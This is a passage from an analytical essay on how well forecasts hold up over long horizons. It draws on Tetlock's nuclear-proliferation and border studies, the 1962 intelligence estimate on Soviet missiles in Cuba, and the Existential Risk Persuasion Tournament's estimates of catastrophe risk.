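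The AI system is also much faster and cheaper than the panel. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a skilled forecaster's week of research and analysis in half an hour. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, the top 15 prize-winners spent about $1.40 per question. Seven of the ten best bot-makers in the following contest were hobbyists. A government could therefore use AI to forecast thousands of near-term questions, update the forecasts every day and check them against events within months. No team of superforecasters could do this at a realistic price.

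## Forecasts of nuclear proliferation and border changes over 25 years

AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to score them on events decades away, so the evidence on long horizons comes from human forecasters. The best of it comes from two exercises run alongside Tetlock's study of political experts. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters put probabilities on events up to 25 years ahead. The last of these questions resolved in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored the answers. The exercises had never been a priority, because few people expected forecasters to show any skill that far ahead.

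### How Tetlock collected the forecasts

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to officially declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if at least one verifiable test explosion backed it. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether a country would lose territory to a secessionist movement or a border would move through force or negotiation.

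Tetlock classed four of the 1988 group as proliferation specialists because they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Under the stricter 1997 test, people were asked to call themselves specialists only if they had written on the subject. Eleven of the 34 qualified on proliferation and nine on borders. The rest were highly educated generalists, so the study compares specialists with well-informed outsiders rather than with the public.

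Forecasters chose probabilities from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. Some complained that this was too coarse for unlikely events, and Tetlock told them to enter 0 if the chance seemed closer to 0 than to 10%. Most forecasters gave all 63 proliferation forecasts in about an hour.

Tetlock picked countries that had a nuclear weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly start one. Including countries such as Iceland and Fiji, which were never likely to build a bomb, would have made everyone look accurate. India and Pakistan became nuclear powers in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both years' lists and India only on the first, which makes five positive outcomes among 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. For borders, Tetlock chose disputes and secessionist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine leading to a border change. Nine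 of the 40 did, a base rate of 23%.

### Specialists did better on bombs but not on borders

The proliferation specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034 over the three horizons, and the other forecasters had 0.057. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. The table shows the scores by horizon, along with those of a forecaster who assigns every question the base rate for that horizon.

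| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Proliferation: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecaster has an unfair advantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often these events would happen over the next 25 years. Even so, the specialists' error on 25-year proliferation forecasts was half that of the base-rate forecaster. On 25-year border forecasts, both groups were only slightly more accurate than it was.

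The specialists' lead came almost entirely from discrimination. Both groups were well calibrated on proliferation, but the specialists' discrimination score was 0.046, twice the others' 0.023. Over 25 years, the specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not, while the others gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put a country's chances above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply more alarmed about their own subject.

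Forecast error grew with the horizon on both topics, by about 0.005 Brier points for each additional year on borders and 0.002 on proliferation. Borders are more likely to change within 25 years than within five, which makes the later forecasts harder, but this cannot explain why error grew faster on borders, because the base-rate forecaster's error rose by about 0.08 on both topics.

A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate shows the same pattern. It is how often forecasters gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not. Guessing would get this right half the time. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to three commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that proliferation specialists got it right 98% of the time at five years and 97% at 25. On borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75% for specialists and others alike.

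One of the commentators, Treisman, suggests that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs certain materials, engineers and a government willing to endure sanctions, and a specialist can check for each. Borders change in too many ways for a similar checklist to work. If Treisman is right, expertise may also help with some long-range forecasts about AI more than others. It may help predict whether a country can make its own advanced chips in ten years, because that depends on physical bottlenecks a specialist can study, as with proliferation. It may help less in predicting whether a pause in training gives a rival a lasting military advantage by 2045, because that depends on politics in several countries at once, which makes the question more like forecasting border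 changes.

### What sceptics and optimists can each claim

Tetlock and colleagues designed the study to test two schools of thought against each other. Radical sceptics believe that small accidents change the course of history so often that nobody can forecast politics over long periods, and that anyone who seems to have done so was lucky. Meliorists, the study's term for moderate optimists, also expect accuracy to fall over longer periods, but they think it falls at different rates in different fields and that some people know enough to do better than others.

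The optimists can now cite systematic evidence of forecasting skill over 25 years, where before they had only anecdotes. The sceptics can point out that experts predicted border changes no better than non-experts, and that the researchers chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well. The researchers concede this, and worry that both sides could explain away almost any result.

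The researchers' remedy is for sceptics and optimists to commit to predictions before the next study. They measure the specialists' advantage by an effect size, the average gap between the two groups' scores divided by how much that gap varies across questions. For proliferation it was 0.40. A sceptic might predict an effect size of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an optimist 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The proliferation result would then be four standard deviations from the sceptic's prediction but only 1.3 from the optimist's, so the sceptic should change their view a lot. But nobody made these predictions in 1988, and proliferation was one of only two subjects, so a sceptic could still call the result an outlier.

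### How much rests on India and Pakistan

The favourable result rests on very little data. In their reply to the commentators, Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a government that acted whenever a specialist put the five-year chance of proliferation at 30% or more would have caught 82% of proliferation events, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. But Pakistan, after the 1997 survey, was the only country on the lists that went nuclear within five years of a forecast, so the 82% means that nine of eleven specialists put its chance at 30% or more.

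The statistical test has a similar weakness. It gives a p-value below 0.001 for the specialists' advantage, but it treats 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as independent evidence. Most of these combinations repeat the same countries across two surveys and three overlapping horizons, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

Another worry is that the scores depend on history, which could easily have gone differently. Tetlock and his coauthors asked colleagues which outcomes had been close calls, and a nuclear-armed Iran was the only one they judged at least moderately plausible. They then rescored the forecasts as if Iran had become a nuclear power. The effect size for the specialists' advantage rose slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43, because the specialists had given Iran a higher chance than the others had (52% against 46% over 25 years). Counting Saudi Arabia,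 Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers too cut it to 0.36. The specialists kept their advantage in both cases, but Tetlock and his coauthors expect it would vanish if even more countries were counted.

India and Pakistan affect the comparison more than Iran does. Over 25 years, the specialists put the probability of proliferation at 75% for India and 71% for Pakistan, while the others put it at 54% and 51%. If neither country had ever tested openly, the specialists would have scored much worse, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that their 25-year lead on proliferation would have almost disappeared. The authors and their colleagues didn't think events had come close to turning out differently, but they were judging in 2022, when they knew the outcome. Pakistan tested after India did, so the specialists' success may depend largely on one decision in Delhi. On a separate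 question about nuclear war, a single war before 2022 would have put the specialists behind the others.

The study's design also limits what it can show about strategic questions. Tetlock and colleagues looked for variables that change in at least 5% but less than 25% of cases over 25 years. An event that has never happened would not qualify. Also, 65% of all forecasts were 0, which on this scale covers everything up to about 5%. A forecaster who gave a rival a 4% chance of gaining a lasting military advantage would have entered 0, as would one who thought it practically impossible. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish small long-range risks from negligible ones.

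Even so, the specialists beat a baseline set with hindsight, though they made about one forecast a minute and had no training or teammates. The study makes it plausible that some people can forecast some slow-moving political developments over 25 years, but it doesn't establish a general rate at which accuracy declines.

### Why so few long forecasts can be scored

Muehlhauser (2019) searched for other long-range forecasts from the twentieth century to check, on behalf of a grantmaking foundation that wanted to know how far to rely on its own forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concluded that we can learn very little from these historical forecasts.

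Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 but did not specify what such a machine would have to do. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Its accuracy depends on where each city's boundaries are drawn, and the available figures did not cover 2000 exactly.

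Few of these forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. There is usually no baseline either, such as a simple extrapolation or a poll of educated people at the time, so nobody can tell whether the correct forecasts were hard to make. For example, "World population will exceed five billion in ten years" may be correct without showing any skill. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since even the most prominent long-range studies seem to have had no plan for checking the results.

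Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of old forecasts to get around these problems, but he found that many of them also made the new study hard to learn from. He considered Tetlock's work the closest thing to a proper test, and in 2019 its 25-year forecasts still had three years to run. Evidence is scarce because hardly anyone has written precise questions, recorded probabilities and then waited decades for the results, so the scarcity is not a sign that long forecasts usually fail.

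Muehlhauser quotes Tetlock as writing in 2015 that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitical or economic events ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that experts' accuracy had declined toward chance at five years. When Muehlhauser checked the figures in *Expert Political Judgment*, he found that accuracy fell less between short and longer forecasts than he had assumed from hearing this claim.

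### Why raw scores mislead across horizons

The proliferation specialists averaged 0.034 on forecasts of up to 25 years, much better than the superforecasters' average of 0.093 on questions lasting months. But most of the proliferation questions were about countries such as Sweden and Brazil that were never likely to test a bomb, whereas IARPA wanted the superforecasters' questions to have uncertain answers. The specialists' better score therefore does not show that the distant future is easier to predict.

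The same thing happens on public forecasting sites. Charles Dillon of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record predictions. The average Brier score was 0.162 for forecasts less than a year ahead and 0.140 for those more than five years ahead, so the forecasters appeared to be more accurate on the longer-range forecasts.

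Dillon's likely explanation is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose forecasters' error scores are 0.20 a month ahead and 0.22 a year ahead on close elections, and 0.02 and 0.04 on borders. They do worse at the longer horizon on both subjects, but if 80% of the month-ahead questions are about elections and 80% of the year-ahead questions are about borders, their average score improves from 0.164 at a month to 0.076 at a year.

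Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this problem. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous researcher niplav did this with data from PredictionBook and Metaculus, and found that forecasts generally improved as a question's resolution approached. Across different questions, forecasts were slightly more accurate for longer horizons, though the relationship was close to zero. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. The estimates ranged from less than a day to 10²¹ years, depending on the data and the curve fitted to them, so this kind of extrapolation is useless at present.

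Tetlock and colleagues also extrapolate beyond 25 years, by fitting a curve to the error at 5, 10 and 25 years. On this projection, proliferation specialists forecasting a century ahead would still beat someone who always says 50%, while forecasts on borders would fall to that level just after 50 years. Always saying 50% is a very weak benchmark for events this rare, and three horizons are too few to show how accuracy declines between 25 and 100 years.

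Muehlhauser's review, published by Open Philanthropy, includes more encouraging evidence from an unpublished report by the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance, but superforecasters did substantially better and were about as accurate as they were at 125 days. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters' accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods. But the 375-day figure includes only questions that stayed open for more than a year. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so this comparison could have the same flaw as Dillon's.

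Correcting for a bias found in one set of long-range forecasts can make another set less accurate. On PredictionBook, events more than a year away happened less often than forecasters expected. Dillon fitted a rough correction that would lower a 60% forecast for an event more than five years away to about 41%. In Tetlock's study, the average 25-year forecast was about six percentage points too high on proliferation but three points too low on borders, so Dillon's correction would have made the border forecasts worse. Before correcting a forecast about AI in 2045, a leader would need to know whether it resembles the proliferation forecasts or the border forecasts.

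### Economic averages at 10, 25 and 50 years

Economists have much longer records. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six simple statistical models on ten variables, including growth, inflation and interest rates. They used 136 series from up to 18 countries, most running from the 1870s to 2020. Each model used the first 48 years of a series to forecast its average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. They then moved forward a year and repeated the forecasts.

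In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Econometrics*, Lunsford and West examined models that each gave a range that should contain the outcome 68% of the time. For variables that tend to return to a long-run average, such as growth in income per person, a model that expects a gradual return did well. Its range contained the outcome 70% of the time at 10 years and 66% at 25, taking the median across series. For variables that wander, such as interest rates, the best model assumes that they will stay where they are, apart from random shocks. The corresponding figures were 70% and 72%. At 50 years, Lunsford and West found no model that was well calibrated for either kind of variable.

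These forecasts began in 1919, so they covered the Depression and the Second World War. It is impressive that such simple models stayed calibrated through both, but they did so partly by giving wide ranges. For the variables that drift over time, the successful model's 25-year ranges were typically about six times as wide as those of a model that treats each year as an independent draw from the past. The narrower ranges contained the outcome only 9% of the time.

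Results also varied widely around the medians. In a quarter of the tests on wandering variables, the best model's 68% range for 25 years ahead contained the outcome less than 39% of the time. Each series yields dozens of overlapping forecasts but covers at most four separate 25-year periods or two separate 50-year periods. Lunsford and West chose 68% ranges because they had too little data to check 90% or 95% ones, so their results don't show whether the models are right about the extreme outcomes that a leader worried about catastrophe would ask about.

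An AI forecaster could use the same models, and probably should for questions about average growth or inflation over the next 25 years. The models need decades of past data on the quantity being forecast, and they assume it will keep behaving roughly as it has. There is no such data on the effects of halting AI training, and a forecaster who expects AI to transform the economy would doubt that even growth will follow its past pattern.

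### Whether chance limits every forecaster

On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asked two AI systems in 2026 how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. One said 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring about the research, but all three may have relied on the same evidence and habits of reasoning, and nobody can score their forecasts until 2040.

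Another argument is that better forecasters would not help much. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting has a high "irreducible error", caused by chance in the events themselves, and that people already perform close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They acknowledge that people have minor weaknesses, such as imperfect calibration, and are unsure how much of an advantage this might give AI.

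Even a forecaster who knows an event's true chance, *q*, can expect a Brier score no lower than *q*(1 − *q*). If the true chance is 30%, that is 0.21, only a little better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. If most strategic questions had true chances like this, no amount of intelligence would produce a low average score on them.

Forecasting accuracy surely has some limit, but nobody knows where it is. History runs only once, so we never observe an event's true probability, *q*. Tetlock and colleagues point out that we can't tell whether the yearly risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. A forecaster's average error over many questions gives a rough upper bound on the irreducible error, but no lower bound. If only the generalists had answered the proliferation questions, their error of 0.057 might have looked like the limit. The specialists' error of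 0.034 suggests that a good part of the generalists' error came from ignorance.

The results on borders look more like a limit on how accurate anyone can be, since specialists and generalists did equally well. But averaging forecasts improved accuracy on both topics, and helped most at 25 years, so individual forecasters must have been making errors that they could in principle have avoided. The limit also depends on what a forecaster can find out. India's decision to test would have been much less uncertain to someone who knew what its leaders were planning. An AI system that reads far more than any specialist might reduce error in a similar way, though it can't read about decisions that nobody has made yet.

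Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor on most things but has found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expects the answer within a year or two. If AI forecasters level off at the accuracy of the best humans, that would support the idea of a limit near the human level, and if they pull well ahead, that would refute it. The near ties of 2026 are consistent with either outcome, because AI forecasters would have to match people before overtaking them.

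That contest will settle the matter only for questions that resolve within months. The limit on accuracy could be much lower for events twenty years away. Forecasts of border changes suggest this, because their errors grew faster. If so, AI systems and human experts would do about equally well on such questions, since neither could do much better than the base rate, and a leader would have little reason to rely on either.

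## Intelligence estimates and the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962

Forecasts can also fail at very short range. On 19 September 1962, US intelligence agencies advised their government that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The first ones had probably just arrived. As far as the analysts knew, the Soviet leaders were doing something they had never done before. The mistake had nothing to do with how far ahead the analysts were looking.

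### How well intelligence analysts forecast on average

Abbot Smith, who helped to write such estimates, tried to work out how often they had been right but found it impossible, as he explains in *On The Accuracy Of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969). The estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments. A great many of these could not be checked, and most of the rest were so easy that a high score would have meant little.

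More than forty years after the Cuban crisis, a Canadian unit kept the records needed for such a score. Its 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. Between 2005 and 2011, they gave most of the forecasts in their internal drafts a probability on a nine-step scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 of these forecasts, which looked ahead about a year at most, in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. Two outside experts judged the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts they both checked.

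The average Brier score was 0.074. In Murphy's formula, this is the calibration error (0.016) minus discrimination (0.182) plus uncertainty (0.240). The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Discrimination was no worse on the questions that experts rated as more important to policy.

The high uncertainty term doesn't show that the questions were hard, because the analysts decided what to forecast and how to word it. A list of obvious forecasts, half that something will happen and half that something won't, would also have a base rate near one half. In a follow-up, Mandel and Barnes (2017) looked for signs that easy topics explained the results. According to *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the analysts did just as well on their reports' key judgments, so easy topics are probably not the main explanation.

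If anything, the analysts were too cautious. Events they called likely happened more often than they said, and events they called unlikely happened less often. This underconfidence was greater on harder and more important questions, which Mandel and Barnes attribute to the pressure of defending each judgment to sceptical managers and officials. They corrected for it by replacing each forecast *f* with

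t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a),

where *a* = 1 changes nothing and higher values push forecasts towards 0 or 1. The best value was 2.2, which cut the typical gap between stated and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

This correction would be dangerous on a question like the one about Cuba. It turns a 10% forecast into 0.8%, and when Mandel and Barnes rounded the results to the unit's scale, every 10% became 0. A leader who would have been warned of a 1 in 10 chance of war would instead read that there was no chance of war. Mandel and Barnes advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. The same caution should apply when a single organisation moves from routine questions to an unprecedented one.

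The study also left out conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgments in the reports. These include forecasts a leader needs before taking an unprecedented step, such as how a rival would respond.

### The argument from precedent

In late July 1962 Soviet ships began carrying arms and personnel to Cuba on an unprecedented scale. On 29 August an American U-2 spy plane photographed anti-aircraft missile sites there. The September estimate, CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), was the agencies' agreed view of what the Soviets were doing. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA board responsible for such estimates, later set out the reasoning behind it. Kent (1964), in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, and the estimate itself give an argument with five steps:

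1. The weapons arriving in Cuba mainly strengthened its air and coastal defences, so the Soviet aim was to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack.
2. An offensive base might provoke that very attack, and the Soviets evidently knew it.
3. Soviet leaders had behaved cautiously in earlier Cold War crises, and putting nuclear missiles abroad would break with their past practice.
4. Americans were so angry about a communist Cuba that the Soviets must have realised how dangerous missiles there would be.
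5. Sending missiles would therefore require a far greater willingness to take risks than the Soviets had shown, so it was unlikely.

The analysts considered why the Soviets might send missiles. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, and bases in Cuba would have given it "considerable military advantage". But the analysts thought a submarine base was more likely, and called either step "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". *Telegram 77871*, sent the day before the agencies approved the estimate, summarised the draft's judgement that missiles were unlikely unless Soviet policy changed radically, and that there was no sign of such a change.

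The agencies had taken much the same view all year. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on an estimate from January, analysts already thought that the value of Soviet bases in the Caribbean would not outweigh the risks. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, did not decide to send the missiles until May, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, so the January forecast concerned a decision that nobody had yet made. By September, the analysts were trying to infer a secret decision that many people in Moscow already knew about.

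### What the analysts knew by 19 September

The analysts had no direct evidence of the missiles when they wrote the estimate. *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba* (Lehman, 1962), an internal review written a month after the crisis, estimates that the first missiles landed between 7 and 15 September. A photograph might have shown them at their sites in western Cuba on 17 September at the earliest, but the last flight over that part of the island had been on 29 August. Reports from people who had seen the missiles on the road reached Washington only after the estimate was finished.

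The analysts also had good reason to distrust such reports. Several hundred reports of Soviet weapons in Cuba had come in before the Soviet Union sent any. The CIA's files held 211 reports of missile activity there from before 1962, and every one was false or a misreading of something else. But all 211 came from a time when Cuba had no such missiles, so analysts could not use them to judge how reliable reports would be once missiles arrived.

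Lehman faults the analysts for neglecting indirect evidence. The buildup was much faster than earlier Soviet arms programmes, and Soviet personnel were very probably manning the new sites. The Soviets had also taken a new kind of risk that August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands, when six submarines with Soviet crews went on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. This risked a clash with an American ally. Lehman concedes that the patrols were far less dangerous than sending missiles to Cuba, but they showed that the Soviets were already becoming less cautious.

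John McCone, the director of central intelligence, did expect missiles. He cabled from his holiday on the French Riviera that he found such extensive and costly air defences hard to explain. He suspected they were meant to keep American planes away while the Soviets installed offensive missiles. McCone had the same facts as the analysts, but he reasoned from the purpose of the defences, while they relied on past Soviet behaviour. He was right, but a single forecast, whether correct or mistaken, is a poor measure of skill.

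### Kent's defence

Kent admits that the estimate was wrong but denies that his analysts were careless. They had asked whether the Soviets might send missiles and weighed the little evidence they had with open minds. Without direct evidence, he argues, they could only reason from indirect signs and precedent. If they had instead assumed the worst every time, leaders would have either stopped listening or been frightened into bad decisions.

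Kent mainly argues that the Soviets made a bigger mistake than the analysts did. The analysts correctly expected the United States to react strongly, while Khrushchev expected to get away with putting missiles in Cuba and had to withdraw them. Kent writes that his team missed the Soviet decision "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thinks no method can reliably predict when an adversary is about to make a dramatic error.

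This works better as an excuse for the analysts than as a defence of the estimate. They had to predict what the Soviet leaders would do, wise or not. Leaders sometimes blunder, so a forecast should allow for blunders even if nobody can tell when one is coming. Kent says that when a foreign leader departs violently from normal behaviour, an analyst without hard evidence "will probably misestimate him every time". A government that accepts this should expect its estimates to be least reliable when a surprise would matter most.

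The Soviet decision was also less irrational than Kent implies. Michael Douglas Smith notes in *The Perils of Analysis* (2007) that Khrushchev feared an American invasion of Cuba and thought that missiles would prevent one if they were ready to fire before the Americans found them. The analysts were therefore right that the Soviets wanted to protect Castro, but they drew the wrong conclusion from this. Kent acknowledges that they never followed the argument this far. Raymond Garthoff thinks they erred chiefly because they failed to appreciate the Soviets' defensive motives.

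Smith also criticises the analysts' untested assumption that Moscow understood how Americans felt about Cuba. He argues that if they had stated this assumption openly, Washington might have told the Soviets directly how Americans felt, although that might not have changed Khrushchev's mind.

### Whether one miss shows bad forecasting

The agencies never put a number on their judgment, so nobody can say exactly how wrong they were. Abbot Smith notes that the estimate does not even state that the Soviets would "probably" not send missiles, though it clearly gives that impression. Kent remembered the wording as "highly unlikely". Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled that the estimate had ruled out a strategic base "without reservation".

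If the analysts had meant 3% and were well calibrated, the event would happen in about three of every hundred such forecasts. The chance that at least one of 100 independent 3% events happens is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A group that makes hundreds of these forecasts and sees none of the events happen is probably too cautious, as the Canadian analysts were.

A miss is still some evidence of poor calibration. Suppose a leader suspects that events an adviser gives a 3% chance really happen 15% of the time. If the leader picks one of those events at random and finds that it happened, the odds that the suspicion is right, rather than that the adviser is well calibrated, rise fivefold. But the Cuban estimate wasn't picked at random. It is famous because it was wrong, and an equally confident estimate that turned out right would be forgotten. Abbot Smith complains that senior officials judge all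 the estimates by the two or three that matter to them, which is a poor way to measure calibration.

Other estimates give a better reason to doubt that Cuba was simply one of the unlucky three. Abbot Smith, answering a Senate speech that criticised the agencies, gave examples of success that were mostly about technology. In March 1957, for instance, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite by the end of the year, and it did so in October. The failures listed in the speech included the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, which the agencies had described as possible but had not predicted. The senator chose these cases to make a point, so they prove little, but they fit Kent's account of when estimates fail.

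If misses cluster in this way, perfect calibration overall can hide them. Suppose an adviser gave each of 100 events a 3% chance and three of them happened, so the forecasts were perfectly calibrated as a set. Suppose also that in five of the cases a foreign leader was considering a break with past policy, and that all three misses were among those five. Events in the group that a government most needs to know about then happened 60% of the time, and the adviser's overall record would mislead a leader who asked only about that group.

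### How little the miss affects the average

If a forecaster gives an event a 3% chance and it happens, the Brier score for that forecast is (0.03 − 1)² = 0.9409, close to the worst possible. Over 100 questions, that error adds only 0.0094 to the average. The forecaster could make up for it by saying 10% instead of 14% on the other 99 questions, if none of those events happens. In an unweighted average, slightly better forecasts of routine events can therefore offset a failure to foresee a nuclear confrontation.

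An obvious remedy is to weight each question by its importance, *w*:

weighted score = Σ w(p − y)² / Σ w.

Suppose the missile question counts as much as the other 99 combined, and those 99 average 0.074, as the Canadian forecasts did. The unweighted score is 0.083, which still looks excellent. The weighted score is 0.51, about twice as bad as always saying 50%.

But the weighted score depends heavily on luck. If the Soviets had not sent the missiles, the same forecasts would have scored 0.037. The 100 weighted questions give only about as much information as four equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Weighting makes the score reflect what the leader cares about, but there are too few important questions to measure skill on them. The organisers also have to fix the weights before the questions resolve. Otherwise the biggest misses will seem the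 most important, and every forecaster will look bad.

Leaders can account for the stakes by acting on grave dangers even when they are unlikely, without any change to how forecasts are scored. Abbot Smith thinks the analysts probably meant that missiles were unlikely, but that the risk was grave enough for the government to prepare for them. Written that way, the estimate would have been much more useful, although its unweighted Brier score would have been no better. A 3% chance of nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida is easily high enough to justify more reconnaissance flights. Lehman found no evidence that the estimate had discouraged any flights, so the mistake may have done less harm than people tend to think.

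### Choosing a reference class when a pattern may break

The third step of the argument relied on the absence of past cases. According to Lehman, the analysts noted that the Soviet Union had not put such missiles even in the Eastern European countries it controlled. In fact, it had stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany in 1959, a deployment covered in Uhl and Ivkin's *Operation Atom* (2001). According to the account in *Contemporary History*, the warheads arrived under heavy guard that April and were taken to their bunkers at night. Lehman still called a deployment outside the Soviet Union unprecedented after the Cuban crisis, so he evidently did not know about the East German missiles.

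Knowing of one past deployment would not have made missiles in Cuba seem likely, but the analysts could no longer have claimed that the Soviets never did such things. Even with perfect knowledge of the past, they would have had to decide which cases were relevant. McCone had pointed out in August that the Soviets could justify missiles in Cuba by citing American ones in Italy and Turkey. The table shows how much the choice of cases mattered.

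| Reference class | Past cases | Missiles in Cuba look |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet nuclear missiles abroad, as the analysts understood it | None | Very unlikely |
| Soviet nuclear missiles abroad, as historians now know it | East Germany, 1959 | Unlikely |
| Soviet conduct in earlier Cold War crises | Mostly cautious | Unlikely |
| Soviet military aid in summer 1962 | Soviet crews on Indonesian war patrols | Possible |
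| Superpowers placing missiles near each other | American missiles in Italy and Turkey | Quite possible |

None of these classes is the correct one. Narrow classes contain close matches to the question but too few to give a reliable frequency, while broad classes contain more cases that may have little to do with it. Forecasters usually average across several classes, which works tolerably when the classes give similar results. Here they differed on whether past Soviet caution was still a guide, which was the point in doubt.

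It helps to separate that doubt from the rest of the forecast. Let *b* be the probability that the leadership has abandoned its old policy, r₀ the chance of missiles if it has not, and r₁ the chance if it has. Then

p = (1 − b) × r₀ + b × r₁.

With invented values of 0.5% for r₀ and 40% for r₁, a 5% chance of a change in policy (*b*) gives a forecast of about 2.5%, and a 30% chance gives about 12%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on *b*. Decades of Soviet caution are good evidence about r₀, but they don't show whether the policy changed in spring 1962. The speed of the buildup and the Indonesian patrols were relevant to that question, but the analysts gave them too little weight. When they judged missiles incompatible with Soviet policy "as we presently estimate it", they were mostly predicting what the Soviets would do if nothing had changed.

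Estimating *b* is hard, and a forecaster who sees a break in every pattern will usually be wrong. It is even harder when the other side wants to hide the change. Khrushchev's plan depended on the Americans not expecting missiles in Cuba until the missiles were ready to fire, so Soviet diplomats drew attention to Berlin. Tournament forecasters rarely face anyone who gains from their being wrong, but a leader racing a rival to build advanced AI might. Base rates can also fail without deception when technology changes quickly. In either case, an AI forecaster that habitually favours the status quo would tend to repeat the mistake of September 1962, even though the same habit would improve its record on ordinary questions.

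## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

People who estimate the chance of human extinction also disagree about whether to expect old patterns to hold. Forecasters with excellent short-term records tend to think extinction is much less likely than people who study the dangers professionally do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited both groups, offered them money to persuade each other, and planned to check later whose short-term forecasts had come true. The tournament is the most direct attempt yet to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term judgment to trust.

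### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. Karger and colleagues had earlier proposed holding forecasters accountable for short-term accuracy while looking for ways to advance long-term debates that tend to stall. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in the tournament. The experts included AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk broadly.

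Participants first forecast alone. They then held online discussions in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later saw other groups' forecasts and reasons. They debated 59 questions, which the institute counts as 172, presumably because many covered several dates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours each.

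The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. If humans were extinct by 2100, no one could collect a prize for having forecast it, so the institute also rewarded arguments that persuaded other participants and accurate predictions of their forecasts.

### The estimates for 2100

In the tournament, a catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. In the two rows on AI, the experts are all AI specialists.

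| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. People who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This pattern might reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, and knowledge of AI can't easily explain it.

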